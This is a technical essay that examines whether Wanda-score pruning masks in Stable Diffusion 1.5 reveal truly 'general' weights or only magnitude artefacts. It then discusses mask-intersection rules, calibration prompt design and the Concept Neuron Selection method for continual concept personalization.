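The favoured elements in this simulation have no function. They are in several sets only because they are more likely to be in any set. A weight with a large magnitude has the same advantage under the Wanda score, whatever the prompt.

Masks can also agree because they have a common history. In *One Loop, Two Gains*, Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026) trained image classifiers with six rules for choosing which pictures to label next, and kept about 5% of the weights each time. The resulting masks had an IoU roughly ten times the chance level of 0.026. Tscheschner and colleagues interpret this as evidence that all six rules converge on a shared core of parameters. They may be right, but the runs started from the same initial weights and labelled pictures, and their masks were identical after the first round, so some of the later agreement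 could be left over from that start.

Two masks can do the same job even if they barely overlap. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) trained 20 copies of a language model on tasks such as school mathematics, updating only a random 1% of the weights in each copy. The masks had an average IoU of about 0.005, the level expected by chance, yet nearly all the copies did at least as well as a model with every weight trained.

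A more demanding baseline for the general neurons would keep the magnitude of every weight and randomly shuffle the input norms for each simulated prompt. If the resulting masks also shared about half their weights, the 53% overlap would not need to be explained by what generating images requires.

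## Why many weights are selected for every prompt

Liao and colleagues attribute their 53% to the weights' function, but the way the Wanda score is calculated could produce the same result. The score multiplies a weight's magnitude, which is the same for every prompt, by the strength of its input, which may not change much. A large weight with a steady input would therefore enter every mask even if it wasn't necessary for generating any picture.

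Both explanations can be true of the same weight. But we need only a few facts about the text encoder to calculate how much overlap the scoring would produce, so we can do that before considering what the weights do.

### The part of the score that never changes

Taking logarithms splits the score into a sum:

$$\log S_{ij} = \log|W_{ij}| + \log\|X_j\|_2$$

Only the second term depends on the prompt. For the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5, it has just 768 values, one for each component of a text vector.

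Take two weights in row $i$, on inputs $j$ and $k$. The weight on input $j$ scores higher when

$$\frac{|W_{ij}|}{|W_{ik}|} > \frac{\|X_k\|_2}{\|X_j\|_2}.$$

The ratio of the two weights' magnitudes is the same for every prompt, so the weights change order between prompts only if the ratio of input norms is below it for one prompt and above it for the other. A weight near the top of its row usually needs more than one such swap to leave the mask, because it has to fall behind every weight ranked between it and the cut-off.

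Sun and colleagues included inputs in the score because one feature can be far stronger than another within the same text. This difference affects which weights enter a mask, but masks differ between prompts only if the relative strength of features changes from one prompt to the next.

Comparing a weight's scores on two sets of prompts cancels the fixed term, which is the weight's magnitude. Chavhan and colleagues keep a weight only if it ranks near the top for prompts with the concept and also scores higher there than for matching prompts without it. Because the magnitude is the same in both scores, the second condition holds whenever the input norm is larger with the concept. All the weights on one input therefore pass or fail this condition together. The condition also requires no margin, so a feature that barely responds to the concept can pass because of a tiny fluctuation.

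### How much overlap the fixed part would produce

The fixed term matters most when magnitudes differ much more between weights than input norms differ between prompts. If the weights in a row follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the variance of $\log|W|$ is $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23. This variance does not depend on the scale of the weights, because multiplying them all by a constant only shifts their logarithms. The standard deviation is about 1.1, which corresponds to a factor of about three in magnitude.

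Now suppose that each input norm varies between prompts by about 20%, independently of the others, so that its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between the log scores for two prompts is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi^2/8}{\pi^2/8 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.97.$$

This is an illustration, since trained weights are not exactly normal and the 20% is an assumption. A difference between features that persists across prompts, such as one input always being twice as strong as another, would add to the fixed part and raise the correlation further.

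Even at a correlation of 0.97, masks can still differ near the cut-off, and the differences accumulate as more masks are intersected. The next table applies the same assumptions to masks that keep the top 30% of weights. Its last three columns give the approximate share of one mask that is common to all the prompts.

| Variation in input norms | Correlation of log scores | 2 prompts | 20 prompts | 100 prompts |
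|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 91% | 71% | 61% |
| 20% | 0.97 | 82% | 45% | 30% |
| 40% | 0.89 | 68% | 13% | 3% |

Random masks of this density would overlap by 30% for two prompts and by almost nothing for 20. Normally distributed magnitudes and moderately steady inputs are therefore enough to produce overlaps as large as those in Stable Diffusion, without any assumption about what each weight does.

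The match isn't perfect. The norms would have to vary by about 12% to give a shared portion of 53% across 100 prompts. To give the overlap that Liao and colleagues found between two prompts with no words in common, they would have to vary by between 25% and 45%, depending on whether the reported 0.64 is an IoU or a share of one mask. With 12% variation, the shared portion would also drop by four or five percentage points between the fiftieth and the hundredth prompt, whereas the measured curve levelled off. A mixture of features, some with nearly constant norms and others with norms that vary a lot, would probably fit better. The two measurements used different kinds of prompts, so this is only weak evidence.

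Language models provide some indirect evidence that input norms are steady. Sun and colleagues normally calibrate Wanda on 128 texts. When they used only one, the half-pruned LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.66, not much worse than the usual 7.26. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) points out that the calibration data affect Wanda only through the input norms. The norms from one text were therefore apparently a fair substitute for those from 128. But two different masks can give similar perplexity, so this result doesn't measure how much the masks changed.

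### The start token and the padding

Some weights may be selected for every prompt because parts of the text input are always the same. As *STEDiff* (2026) describes, Stable Diffusion's tokenizer puts a start token before the words and an end token after them, then repeats the end token until there are 77 tokens. A prompt of ten tokens becomes one start token, ten word tokens and 66 copies of the end token.

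In the causal text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The start token always comes first, so its vector is the same for every prompt.

Liao and colleagues define the norm over all the tokens of the text features and mention no exclusions. They don't say whether their token count includes padding, but the standard encoder returns all 77 vectors, so the norm presumably includes both the start token and the padding.

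For most features, one constant vector among 77 would make little difference to the norm. The squared norm is the sum of the squared values from all the tokens, so a start token with a value of ordinary size contributes about 1/77 of it. The start token matters much more for a feature where its value is unusually large. Suppose its value is 25 and every other token's is 1. The norm is then $\sqrt{625+76}$, or 26.5. If another prompt doubled all the other values, the norm would rise by only 15%, to $\sqrt{625+304}$, or 30.5. Without the start token, the norm would have doubled.

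In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the padding vectors change with the prompt. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found that the padding vectors in version 1.4 are nearly copies of the first end-token vector, which summarizes the whole prompt. Swapping only that end-token vector between two prompts had no visible effect, but when they swapped the padding vectors as well, the image followed the other prompt.

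They also tested 458 prompts that make the model reproduce a training image. They scored each altered image for similarity to the original, counting anything above 0.5 as a copy. Setting the first end-token vector to zero left the score at 0.95, while setting the padding to zero lowered it to 0.07.

*Padding Tone* (2025) reaches a different conclusion for Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL. It replaced the padding vectors with ones encoded without a prompt, and the images matched their prompts as well as before. The two findings are compatible because the models pad differently. According to Kim and No, version 2.1 fills the empty positions with a neutral token, an exclamation mark, instead of the end token. The general neurons were found in version 1.5, which pads the same way as 1.4.

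For a short prompt in version 1.5, the norm of a typical feature is therefore roughly $\sqrt{66}$ times its value in the end-token vector. This norm will vary little between prompts if their end-token vectors have a large part in common. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) gives one reason to expect this. In the last layer of CLIP's text encoder, an average of 0.68 of the end token's attention goes to the start token, which contributes the same information for every text. This doesn't show how large the common part is, because the end token also collects information in earlier layers, and a large share of attention can contribute a small vector. For a norm to vary by about 20%, the part of the end-token value that depends on the prompt would have to be about a fifth the size of the common part. This ratio would be easy to measure, but Liao and colleagues don't report it.

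The norm also weights tokens very differently than the denoiser does. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, found that the start token receives more than 0.9 of the cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5 on average, while the words and end tokens share the rest. The norm counts every token equally, so the padding of a short prompt makes up most of the score for nearly every feature.

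### Massive activations

A few features have enormous values in every input. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define these massive activations roughly as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among some 40,000 values in a hidden state, all in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

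These values barely depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the average. By contrast, a value of median size had a standard deviation larger than its average.

A model can produce a nearly constant hidden state without a fixed start token. Qwen3-4B has no dedicated start token, but *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the hidden state containing its massive activation keeps nearly the same size and direction across different tasks and inputs.

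Image generators have massive activations too. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found them in Stable Diffusion 3, in the same dimensions at every image patch. Their size stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew as denoising progressed. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that their size depends largely on the denoising step and that the text has a negligible effect. If these dimensions are inputs to the weights being scored, the same inputs could stand out for every prompt, though how much they stand out might vary between steps.

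These papers don't cover the CLIP text encoder, which supplies the inputs for the general neurons. It is a causal model like the language models above, so its start token is the natural place to look for extreme values. The encoder normalizes each vector before passing it on, which limits each of the 768 components to about 28 before a final learned rescaling. A value near that limit would still dominate the norm over 77 tokens, as in the example with 25.

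But massive activations can't account for most of the general neurons. Each row of a key or value matrix has 768 weights. A 30% mask keeps 230 of them, and about 122 are in every mask. If one feature had 100 times the norm of the others, about 99% of the weights on it would enter the mask, including very small ones, but each row has only one weight on that feature. Five such features would therefore account for at most five of the 122. If the scoring explanation is right, the rest must mostly be large weights on ordinary features whose norms are reasonably steady.

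### Constant inputs can still do general work

An input can be useful even if it never changes. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by altering the massive activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B. When they set four values to zero, perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, while setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no damage. When they replaced the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these values being large, but they don't have to vary. The researchers conclude that they act as biases, fixed amounts that the model adds whatever the input.

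A weight on a constant feature similarly adds the same amount to its output for every prompt, and the model may depend on that amount. If it does, the weight is doing general work, which would support the reading of Liao and colleagues even though the weight scores high for a mechanical reason. The high score and the general role may also share a cause, because if every picture benefits from a certain offset, training would tend to enlarge the weights that supply it.

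Cross-attention is a likely example. The start token receives over 90% of the attention, so the value matrices add nearly the same vector at every position in every image. Value weights that shape this vector therefore affect all images. Yi and colleagues suggest that the start token mainly adjusts how much attention is left for the other tokens. If so, the weights that produce the start token's key would control how strongly any prompt influences the image.

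But the same matrices can contain weights that recur across prompts but have no effect. For example, a key weight has no effect if its input feature has the same value for all 77 tokens, because the softmax cancels its contribution. A key weight on a feature that is large for the start token and small for all the others does change how attention is divided. If both features had the same norm for every prompt, equally large weights on them would always get the same Wanda score, even though only the second weight would affect every picture and the first would affect none.

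There is also good evidence that the full score measures more than magnitude. Even when Sun and colleagues ranked weights by magnitude but compared them within rows, as Wanda does, the half-pruned LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 13.41, far above Wanda's 7.26. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared the two rankings using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into more interpretable features. It removed 30% of Gemma 2's weights and could then match 79% of the original features in the version pruned with Wanda, but only 21% in the version pruned by magnitude. Input strength clearly helps identify weights that a language model needs, but these results again concern the low-scoring weights that pruning removes.

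### Tests that would separate the explanations

A direct test is to build a mask without any prompt, by taking the largest 30% of the weights in each row, and count the general neurons it contains. By chance it would contain 30% of them. If it contained nearly all, magnitude alone would predict which weights recur. A fairer version would multiply each magnitude by the feature's average norm over many prompts, since a feature that is always strong can bring small weights into every mask.

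Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, come closest to this test. They found that in language models, Wanda scores correlate strongly with weight magnitude, and Wanda's masks largely coincide with those of magnitude pruning. This agrees with the derivation above. The question remains open for Stable Diffusion, because its text features may vary more or less than the inputs of those models. The large differences between Wanda and magnitude pruning also show that a small disagreement between masks can matter a great deal.

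To test whether the special tokens are responsible, one could recompute the norms without the start token, and then without the end token and padding as well. If the 53% fell sharply without the start token, that token's constant vector would explain much of the figure. The second step is harder to interpret because it leaves only the ten or so word tokens of a typical prompt, and norms over so few tokens would vary more anyway. It would also discard the end-token and padding vectors, which carry most of the prompt's meaning in version 1.5.

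The most informative test would be to randomly shuffle the weights within each row, keep the real text features, and compute the masks again. Shuffling preserves the magnitudes but destroys the learned pattern of which inputs affect which outputs, so usefulness for generating images could not explain why weights recur in the shuffled matrices. If recurring weights still made up about half of each mask, the 53% would be no evidence of general function. The illustration with normal weights predicts roughly this outcome, because it uses only the distribution of the magnitudes. If the trained matrices had clearly more recurring weights than the shuffled ones, it would mean that training had placed large weights on steady features, as the functional explanation predicts.

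Liao and colleagues report none of these tests. Their control experiment trains randomly chosen weights instead of the concept weights, which tests the choice of concept weights but doesn't explain why the general ones recur. Nobody else seems to have published the tests for Stable Diffusion either, though they require only the text encoder and the key and value matrices. The tests could establish why the same weights are repeatedly selected, but finding out whether images depend on those weights would still require changing them and generating images.

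## Choosing the calibration prompts and the rule for combining masks

Liao and colleagues use the same AND operation to build both masks. The base mask combines masks from captions of one concept, and the general mask combines masks from 20 varied prompts. An intersection keeps whatever its prompts have in common, so the choice of prompts determines what it isolates.

Separating the weights for one dog from the general weights requires prompts about other things. Adding more captions of the dog won't separate them, because all of those captions share both kinds of weights. If the other prompts all describe outdoor scenes, the weights for outdoor scenes will look general too.

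### Intersecting prompts about one fact

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of intersecting across prompts that share one thing, in this case a fact. It looks for the units that express the fact in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, one prompt is "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and others reword it. Dai and colleagues expected the units for the fact to recur across the wordings, and the units for grammar and vocabulary to drop out if the wordings were diverse enough.

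They scored each unit by raising its value from zero to its actual value $\bar w$ and adding up the effect on the probability $P$ of the correct answer:

$$\text{Attr} = \bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha = P(\bar w)-P(0)$$

The last step follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The score is therefore the drop in probability from setting that one unit to zero, whereas the Wanda score doesn't measure any effect on the model's output. For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the units that scored more than 20% of the highest score. They then kept those shared by more than 70% of the prompts, adjusting that threshold until an average of two to five units remained, so the small number of "knowledge neurons" per fact is partly their choice.

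They found 4.13 units per fact on average. Two facts of the same kind, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 units, while two facts of different kinds shared only 0.09. Setting a fact's units to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average.

When Dai and colleagues scored units by activation alone in the same paper, facts of different kinds shared 1.92 of about four units, and zeroing a fact's units lowered the probability of its answer by only 1.5%. This bears directly on general neurons because the units selected without regard to their effect on the output recurred across unrelated facts but hardly affected the answers.

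Later work has cast doubt on whether the method finds knowledge. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar and found one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching such units off shifted the probabilities but changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Suppressing the plural unit also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the units follow patterns of word co-occurrence and that the knowledge neuron thesis is "at best, an oversimplification". Prompts about one fact share these patterns as well as the fact itself, so intersecting their masks can't separate the two.

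Different wordings may also have very few units in common. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared the units found for different wordings of the same fact. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three methods of finding the units. For these facts, only about 3% of the units found for any wording appeared for more than one. Even for the consistent facts, the figure was under 20%. Erasing the units found for one wording of an inconsistent fact had little effect on the others. Erasing the units found for all the wordings worked better, but it doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

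In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found the opposite problem in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Balogh listed the 20 highest-scoring units for each of 20 prompts about different facts, and eight units each appeared in 16 to 19 of the lists. Zeroing a prompt's top 20 units raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, so these units weren't storing the answers. Units this common would probably survive an intersection over wordings of any one fact, and only a comparison with other facts would show that they aren't specific to that fact. Dai and colleagues found almost no such sharing in BERT, but they studied a different kind of model and used all its layers.

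### Strict AND against a count threshold

The 70% rule of Dai and colleagues is a count threshold, which keeps a unit or weight if it appears in enough of the masks, while strict AND requires it to appear in all of them. Statisticians have used both rules to choose variables for a regression. *Bolasso* (2008) repeats the selection on many resampled copies of the data and keeps only the variables chosen every time. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) repeat the selection on parts of the data and keep any variable chosen often enough, with a limit on the expected number of false discoveries. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that Bolasso's rule is the special case in which the required share is 100%.

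The two rules have very different effects on nearly general weights. A weight with recurrence rate $f$ survives AND over $K$ independent prompts with probability $f^K$, as in the earlier calculation for 100 descriptions. Under a count threshold, the binomial distribution gives its probability of survival.

| Recurrence rate $f$ | AND, 20 prompts | AND, 100 prompts | At least 80% of 20 | At least 80% of 100 |
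|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | 99.7% | >99.9% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 1% | <0.001% | 63% | 56% |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | <0.001% | 24% | 2% |

AND therefore discards many nearly general weights, and its effective threshold rises with the number of prompts. Solving $f^K = 1/2$ shows that a weight needs a recurrence rate of 0.966 for an even chance of surviving 20 prompts, and 0.993 for 100. Adding prompts keeps shrinking the mask towards the weights that are never absent. With a fixed threshold of 80%, more prompts only improve the estimate of each weight's recurrence rate, and the mask converges to the weights whose rate is above 80%.

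How much this matters for Stable Diffusion depends on how many weights have high recurrence rates below 100%. Liao and colleagues don't report that number, but it can be bounded from their other figures. Each mask selects 30% of the scored weights, so the average recurrence rate is 0.30. About 16% of the weights entered all 100 masks, contributing 0.16 to that average. The other weights contribute the remaining 0.14, so at most 17.5% of the scored weights (0.14 / 0.8) can have a rate of at least 80% without reaching 100%. An 80% rule would therefore give a general mask covering between 16% and about 34% of the scored weights. At the upper end, the mask would be about twice the size of the strict one and larger than any single prompt's mask.

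The earlier illustration with normally distributed magnitudes gives a value within that range. If input norms vary by 12% between prompts, the general mask would be about 65% as large as one prompt's mask under AND over 20 prompts, 53% under AND over 100, and 84% under the 80% rule. Subtracting the 84% mask would leave far fewer weights for a concept than subtracting the 53% mask.

Under AND, a single unusual prompt can greatly shrink the general mask. Suppose 19 prompts share 60% of their masks, and the twentieth is a single misspelled word whose mask contains only two thirds of those shared weights. The general mask falls from 60% to 40%. Under the 80% rule, the shared weights all stay, because each appears in at least 19 masks and needs only 16. One prompt changes each weight's count by at most one, so it affects only weights right at the threshold.

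AND is also more sensitive than the 80% rule to the cut-off for a single mask. Consider a weight that ranks just inside the top 30% and so enters 90% of the masks. If a slightly wider cut-off raised this to 99%, its chance of surviving AND over 20 prompts would rise from 12% to 82%, but its chance under the 80% rule would rise only from 96% to nearly 100%. The 80% rule is more sensitive for weights that recur in close to 80% of masks. Raising a weight's recurrence rate from 0.75 to 0.85 increases its chance of passing from 41% to 83%. More prompts make this boundary sharper, but they don't show that 80% is the right threshold.

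Neither rule works if the scores are too noisy. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) ranked units by a gradient-based score in two language models stuck in repetition loops. Even between runs of the same prompt, the top 100 units overlapped by only about 10% in one model and 21% in the other. Intersecting several such runs would leave almost no units. Stable Diffusion's text-based masks don't vary between runs, so they avoid this problem.

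AND does have one real advantage, which is that a single counterexample is enough to remove a weight. Suppose a share $q$ of the prompts name animals, and a weight enters every mask for those prompts but only a share $b$ of the others. Its recurrence rate is

$$f = q + (1-q)\,b.$$

With 60% animal prompts and $b = 0.5$, the rate is 0.8, so the weight has a better than even chance of passing the 80% rule although it is clearly more associated with animals. With the AND rule and 20 prompts, it would have to enter the masks of all eight non-animal prompts, which has a probability of about 0.4%. A count threshold therefore needs a balanced prompt set. To get most of both benefits, one can sort the prompts into groups, such as animals, objects and landscapes, and require a weight to enter 80% of the masks in each group.

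### What the prompts should vary

Neither rule can remove something that all the prompts share. If every calibration prompt describes a photograph, weights that respond to photographic language look general, and subtracting the general mask removes them from every concept mask. If every prompt names an animal, the general mask includes weights for animals. Subtracting it would mainly harm concepts that resemble the calibration prompts. A new dog would lose weights that it shares with other animals and may need, but there would be little harm to a new house.

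Subject and style are therefore the obvious things to vary, but wording matters too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studied methods for finding circuits, the pathways a language model uses for a task, and found that rephrasing an input could produce a substantially different circuit. Twenty prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by a noun would vary the subject but leave most of the text unchanged. Their masks would overlap partly because of the shared template, and the $f^K$ calculation would no longer apply because the prompts would be far from independent draws.

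The GPT-written descriptions that Liao and colleagues used may well share a style, such as complete English sentences about concrete scenes, and weights that respond to that style would then count as general. This could even help their purpose, because GPT also wrote the captions of the concept photographs, so the base mask would include the same weights and subtraction would remove them. The general mask would then suit those captions but be a less reliable guide to what every picture needs. Someone who wants to measure general weights should include short lists of keywords and prompts written by people.

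The prompts should also vary in length. Padding dominates the input norms of short prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a set of short prompts would favour weights that respond to the padding vectors.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured several of these effects in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. To find the units that respond to each of 188 elements of Python, such as the `for` loop, Wilam listed the properties of a prompt that could vary, including names, nesting, length and nearby code, and drew each at the rate found in a large collection of Python files. This method varies the code around the loop, which handwritten templates hold fixed, while keeping the control that passages of real code lack. Changing these proportions typically changed the result 2.3 times as much as drawing new prompts with the same proportions. Lengthening the prompts affected 2.4%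 of the units for the median element but 49% for `for` loops, although part of this came from the way Wilam adjusted for position in the prompt.

The same approach would suit image prompts. One could list subjects, styles, lengths and sentence forms, and combine them at stated rates so that no subject always appears in the same style. The general mask would still be general only across the variations on that list. For example, if every prompt were in English, the mask could include weights specific to English.

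### How many prompts, and how to check them

For Wilam's average readings, 56 of the 720 prompts were typically enough to come very close to the full result, though some elements needed up to 120. These numbers don't apply to strict AND, because the intersection keeps shrinking as prompts are added. For a count threshold, the standard error of an estimated recurrence rate is $\sqrt{f(1-f)/K}$. Near 0.8, this is 9 percentage points with 20 prompts and 4 with 100, so 20 prompts can't reliably distinguish a rate of 0.7 from one of 0.8. For the key and value matrices, each extra prompt requires only one pass through the text encoder, so there is little reason to stop at 20.

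Plotting a recurrence histogram before choosing a rule would help, because it shows how many weights appear in no masks, in one, in two, and so on. If 20 prompts each gave a mask that selected a random 30% of the weights, most weights would appear in about six masks. A tall bar at 20 with almost nothing between 12 and 19 would mean that AND and an 80% rule give nearly the same general mask. A gradual slope up to 20 would mean that "general" is a matter of degree and that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The histogram can't show what the weights do, because fixed differences in magnitude would also put many weights in nearly all or nearly none of the masks.

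Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, plotted a small version of this for a language model. They used four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks, and counted the units that ranked highly for one, two, three or all four. They then intersected the four sets to find candidates for a group of shared units, usually under 0.2% of the total.

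To test whether four prompts were enough, Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five non-overlapping groups of prompts. The average IoU between the resulting sets ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across models. Sets this small would have an IoU of about 0.001 or less by chance. By comparison, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found an average IoU of 0.56 between circuits found on resampled inputs.

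Anyone building a general mask for an image model could do the same with two disjoint prompt sets. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) uses a similar design for regression, drawing its subsamples as pairs of non-overlapping halves of the data. Comparing the two masks would show how unstable strict AND is. Of the weights with a recurrence rate of 0.95 that appear in at least one of two 20-prompt masks, only about 22% would appear in both under strict AND, compared with over 99% under the 80% rule.

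However, two sets drawn from the same source can agree because they share a bias. All five groups of Ji and colleagues covered the same four kinds of task, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of prompts. For Stable Diffusion, a harder test would compare a general mask from GPT-written descriptions with one from keyword lists or the human-written captions in COCO. The first weights to suspect of responding to prompt style would be those that appear in only one of the two masks.

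## Subtracting the general mask to teach an image model new concepts

Liao and colleagues built the general mask to decide which weights to train when a user adds concepts to Stable Diffusion one after another. A user might add a dog today and a hat next week, then ask for the dog wearing the hat. The model has to learn each concept from a few photographs and still draw everything it learned before, without access to the photographs of earlier concepts. Their method, Concept Neuron Selection (CNS), trains a small set of weights for each concept and leaves the rest of the denoiser unchanged.

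### From photographs to a concept mask

CNS makes a 30% mask of the key and value weights for each photograph's caption and intersects these masks to get the base mask. It then subtracts the general mask, computed from the 20 varied prompts, to get the concept mask, $M^{\text{concept}}$.

Liao and colleagues report in their supplement that about 5% of the key and value weights remain at the end, which is roughly a million weights, or about 0.13% of all the model's parameters. They don't give the size of the base mask, but the general mask covers about 16% of the scored weights, and nearly all of these should also be in the base mask because almost any prompt selects them. Adding the 5% that remain, the base mask would cover about 21%. On this estimate, intersecting the captions' masks removes 9 percentage points from the original 30%, and subtracting the general mask removes another 16.

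CNS keeps the general weights at their pretrained values, whereas an eraser would set them to zero. It also freezes every other weight outside the concept mask, so the subtraction affects only the weights in both masks, which CNS would otherwise train.

### Training with a penalty on shared weights

CNS trains the concept mask together with a vector for a new word that stands for the concept. This takes 500 steps, or about four minutes on a single Nvidia 3090 graphics card. The loss has three parts. The first is the usual denoising loss on the user's photographs. The second, taken from *DreamBooth*, is the same loss on other images of the same kind of subject, which makes the model less likely to draw every dog as the user's dog.

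The third part is a penalty on weights that an earlier concept has already used. For concept number $m$, these are

$$M^{\text{reg}} = M^{\text{concept}}_m \wedge \left(M^{\text{concept}}_1 \vee \dots \vee M^{\text{concept}}_{m-1}\right),$$

and the penalty is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1\|(W_m - W_{m-1})\odot M^{\text{reg}}\|_2 + \lambda_2\|(W_m - W_0)\odot M^{\text{reg}}\|_2.$$

$W_m$ contains the weights during training on the new concept, $W_{m-1}$ their values after the previous concept, and $W_0$ their pretrained values. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so only the shared weights contribute. The first term is meant to preserve earlier concepts, and the second is meant to preserve the model's original abilities.

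These two aims conflict. Suppose a weight started at 0.50, training on the dog moved it to 0.51, and the hat's mask also includes it. The first term favours 0.51 and the second favours 0.50. If $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, the penalty for this one weight is proportional to

$$|w-0.51| + |w-0.50|,$$

which equals 0.01 everywhere between the two values. Training on the hat could therefore undo the dog's change completely at no cost. The same holds for many weights at once, along the straight line between their old and pretrained values. Squaring the norms would put the lowest penalty halfway between, at 0.505, and only a larger $\lambda_1$ makes the formula as written favour the dog. Liao and colleagues don't give their coefficients in the paper or supplement, but Li and colleagues set both to 1 when they re-implemented CNS and describe this as the paper's setting.

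To apply the penalty, CNS has to store a record of which weights earlier concepts used. Liao and colleagues store one mask per concept, though the formula needs only the union of the masks. Storing the union would take one bit per key or value weight, about 3 MB in total, however many concepts there are.

### Which prompts a trained weight affects

Because the general weights stay fixed, Liao and colleagues argue, the pretrained ability associated with them is unaffected. That would follow if a prompt used only the weights in its own mask. But the model multiplies the text features by the whole key and value matrices, whatever the mask. For a token with features $c$, training changes component $i$ of its value vector by

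$$\Delta v_i = \sum_j M^{\text{concept}}_{ij}\,\Delta W_{ij}\,c_j.$$

The token can come from any prompt. After training on a dog, the value vectors for "boat" will also shift, unless the relevant features of "boat" are zero or their effects cancel. The value vectors for earlier concepts shift in the same way, so even completely separate concept masks wouldn't guarantee that learning a new concept would leave the old ones unchanged.

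Freezing the general weights could still limit the damage. If a feature is strong for every prompt, any change to its weights has its full effect on every image. Weights whose inputs are strong mainly for the new concept would be better to train, and subtracting the general mask should favour them.

However, the original magnitude of the weight doesn't appear in the formula. For example, suppose two weights, 0.9 and 0.3, multiply the same input feature but feed different outputs. The larger one may be in the general mask just because of its size, while the smaller one is in the concept mask. On any given prompt, raising either weight by 0.01 changes its output by the same amount, so freezing the larger one and training the smaller one gives other prompts no obvious protection. If most general weights recur because they are large, as the calculation with normally distributed weights suggests,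 subtracting the general mask may protect other prompts much less than its name implies.

Two newer methods limit which inputs a weight change affects. *CLASP* (Gromski, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, a network that generates weight changes for another network. It applies these changes to the key and value matrices only at the concept's class word, such as "dog". All other words in the prompt go through the original matrices.

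Liu, Simsar and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation*, work with directions in the input space. They build on LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product $AB$ of two much thinner matrices. They choose $B$ so that it maps inputs typical of earlier concepts nearly to zero, then freeze it and train only $A$. If $Bx = 0$ for an old input $x$, training $A$ cannot change the output for that input. Over 101 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced average forgetting from 0.037, when both matrices were trainable, to about zero on a similarity score that can reach 1. But a random frozen $B$ did nearly as well, with forgetting also about zero and a final similarity of 0.644, compared with 0.650 for the chosen $B$.

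### Results against other methods

Liao and colleagues tested CNS on three sets of seven concepts, including animals, objects, scenes and styles. Each set came with 35 prompts naming one concept and 7 naming two or three. Three of the comparison methods, Mix-of-Show, Orthogonal Adaptation and Continual Diffusion, use LoRA. Custom Diffusion, by Kumari and colleagues, trains all the key and value weights. The last two columns of the table give the share of choices each method received in a study with ten people.

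| Method | One concept: CLIP-I | One concept: CLIP-T | Several concepts: CLIP-I | Several concepts: CLIP-T | Human choice: likeness (%) | Human choice: prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 72.76 | 72.69 | 65.30 | 65.00 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Custom Diffusion | 67.88 | 74.92 | 65.87 | 68.70 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Mix-of-Show | 75.86 | 75.75 | 65.26 | 70.62 | 20.2 | 22.3 |
| Orthogonal Adaptation | 74.67 | 74.87 | 66.37 | 69.20 | 14.3 | 16.2 |
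| Continual Diffusion | 71.82 | 66.12 | 66.15 | 60.30 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| CNS | 74.88 | 76.95 | 67.21 | 79.22 | 59.8 | 55.1 |

For single concepts, CNS matches the prompt best and comes second to Mix-of-Show on likeness. For prompts with several concepts, it leads the next best method by 8.6 points on CLIP-T but by only 0.84 points on likeness. It is also the only method that scores higher on CLIP-T with several concepts than with one. CNS takes little compute to use because all the concepts are already in one model. Merging seven separately trained concepts took Mix-of-Show 727 seconds and about 63 GB of graphics memory.

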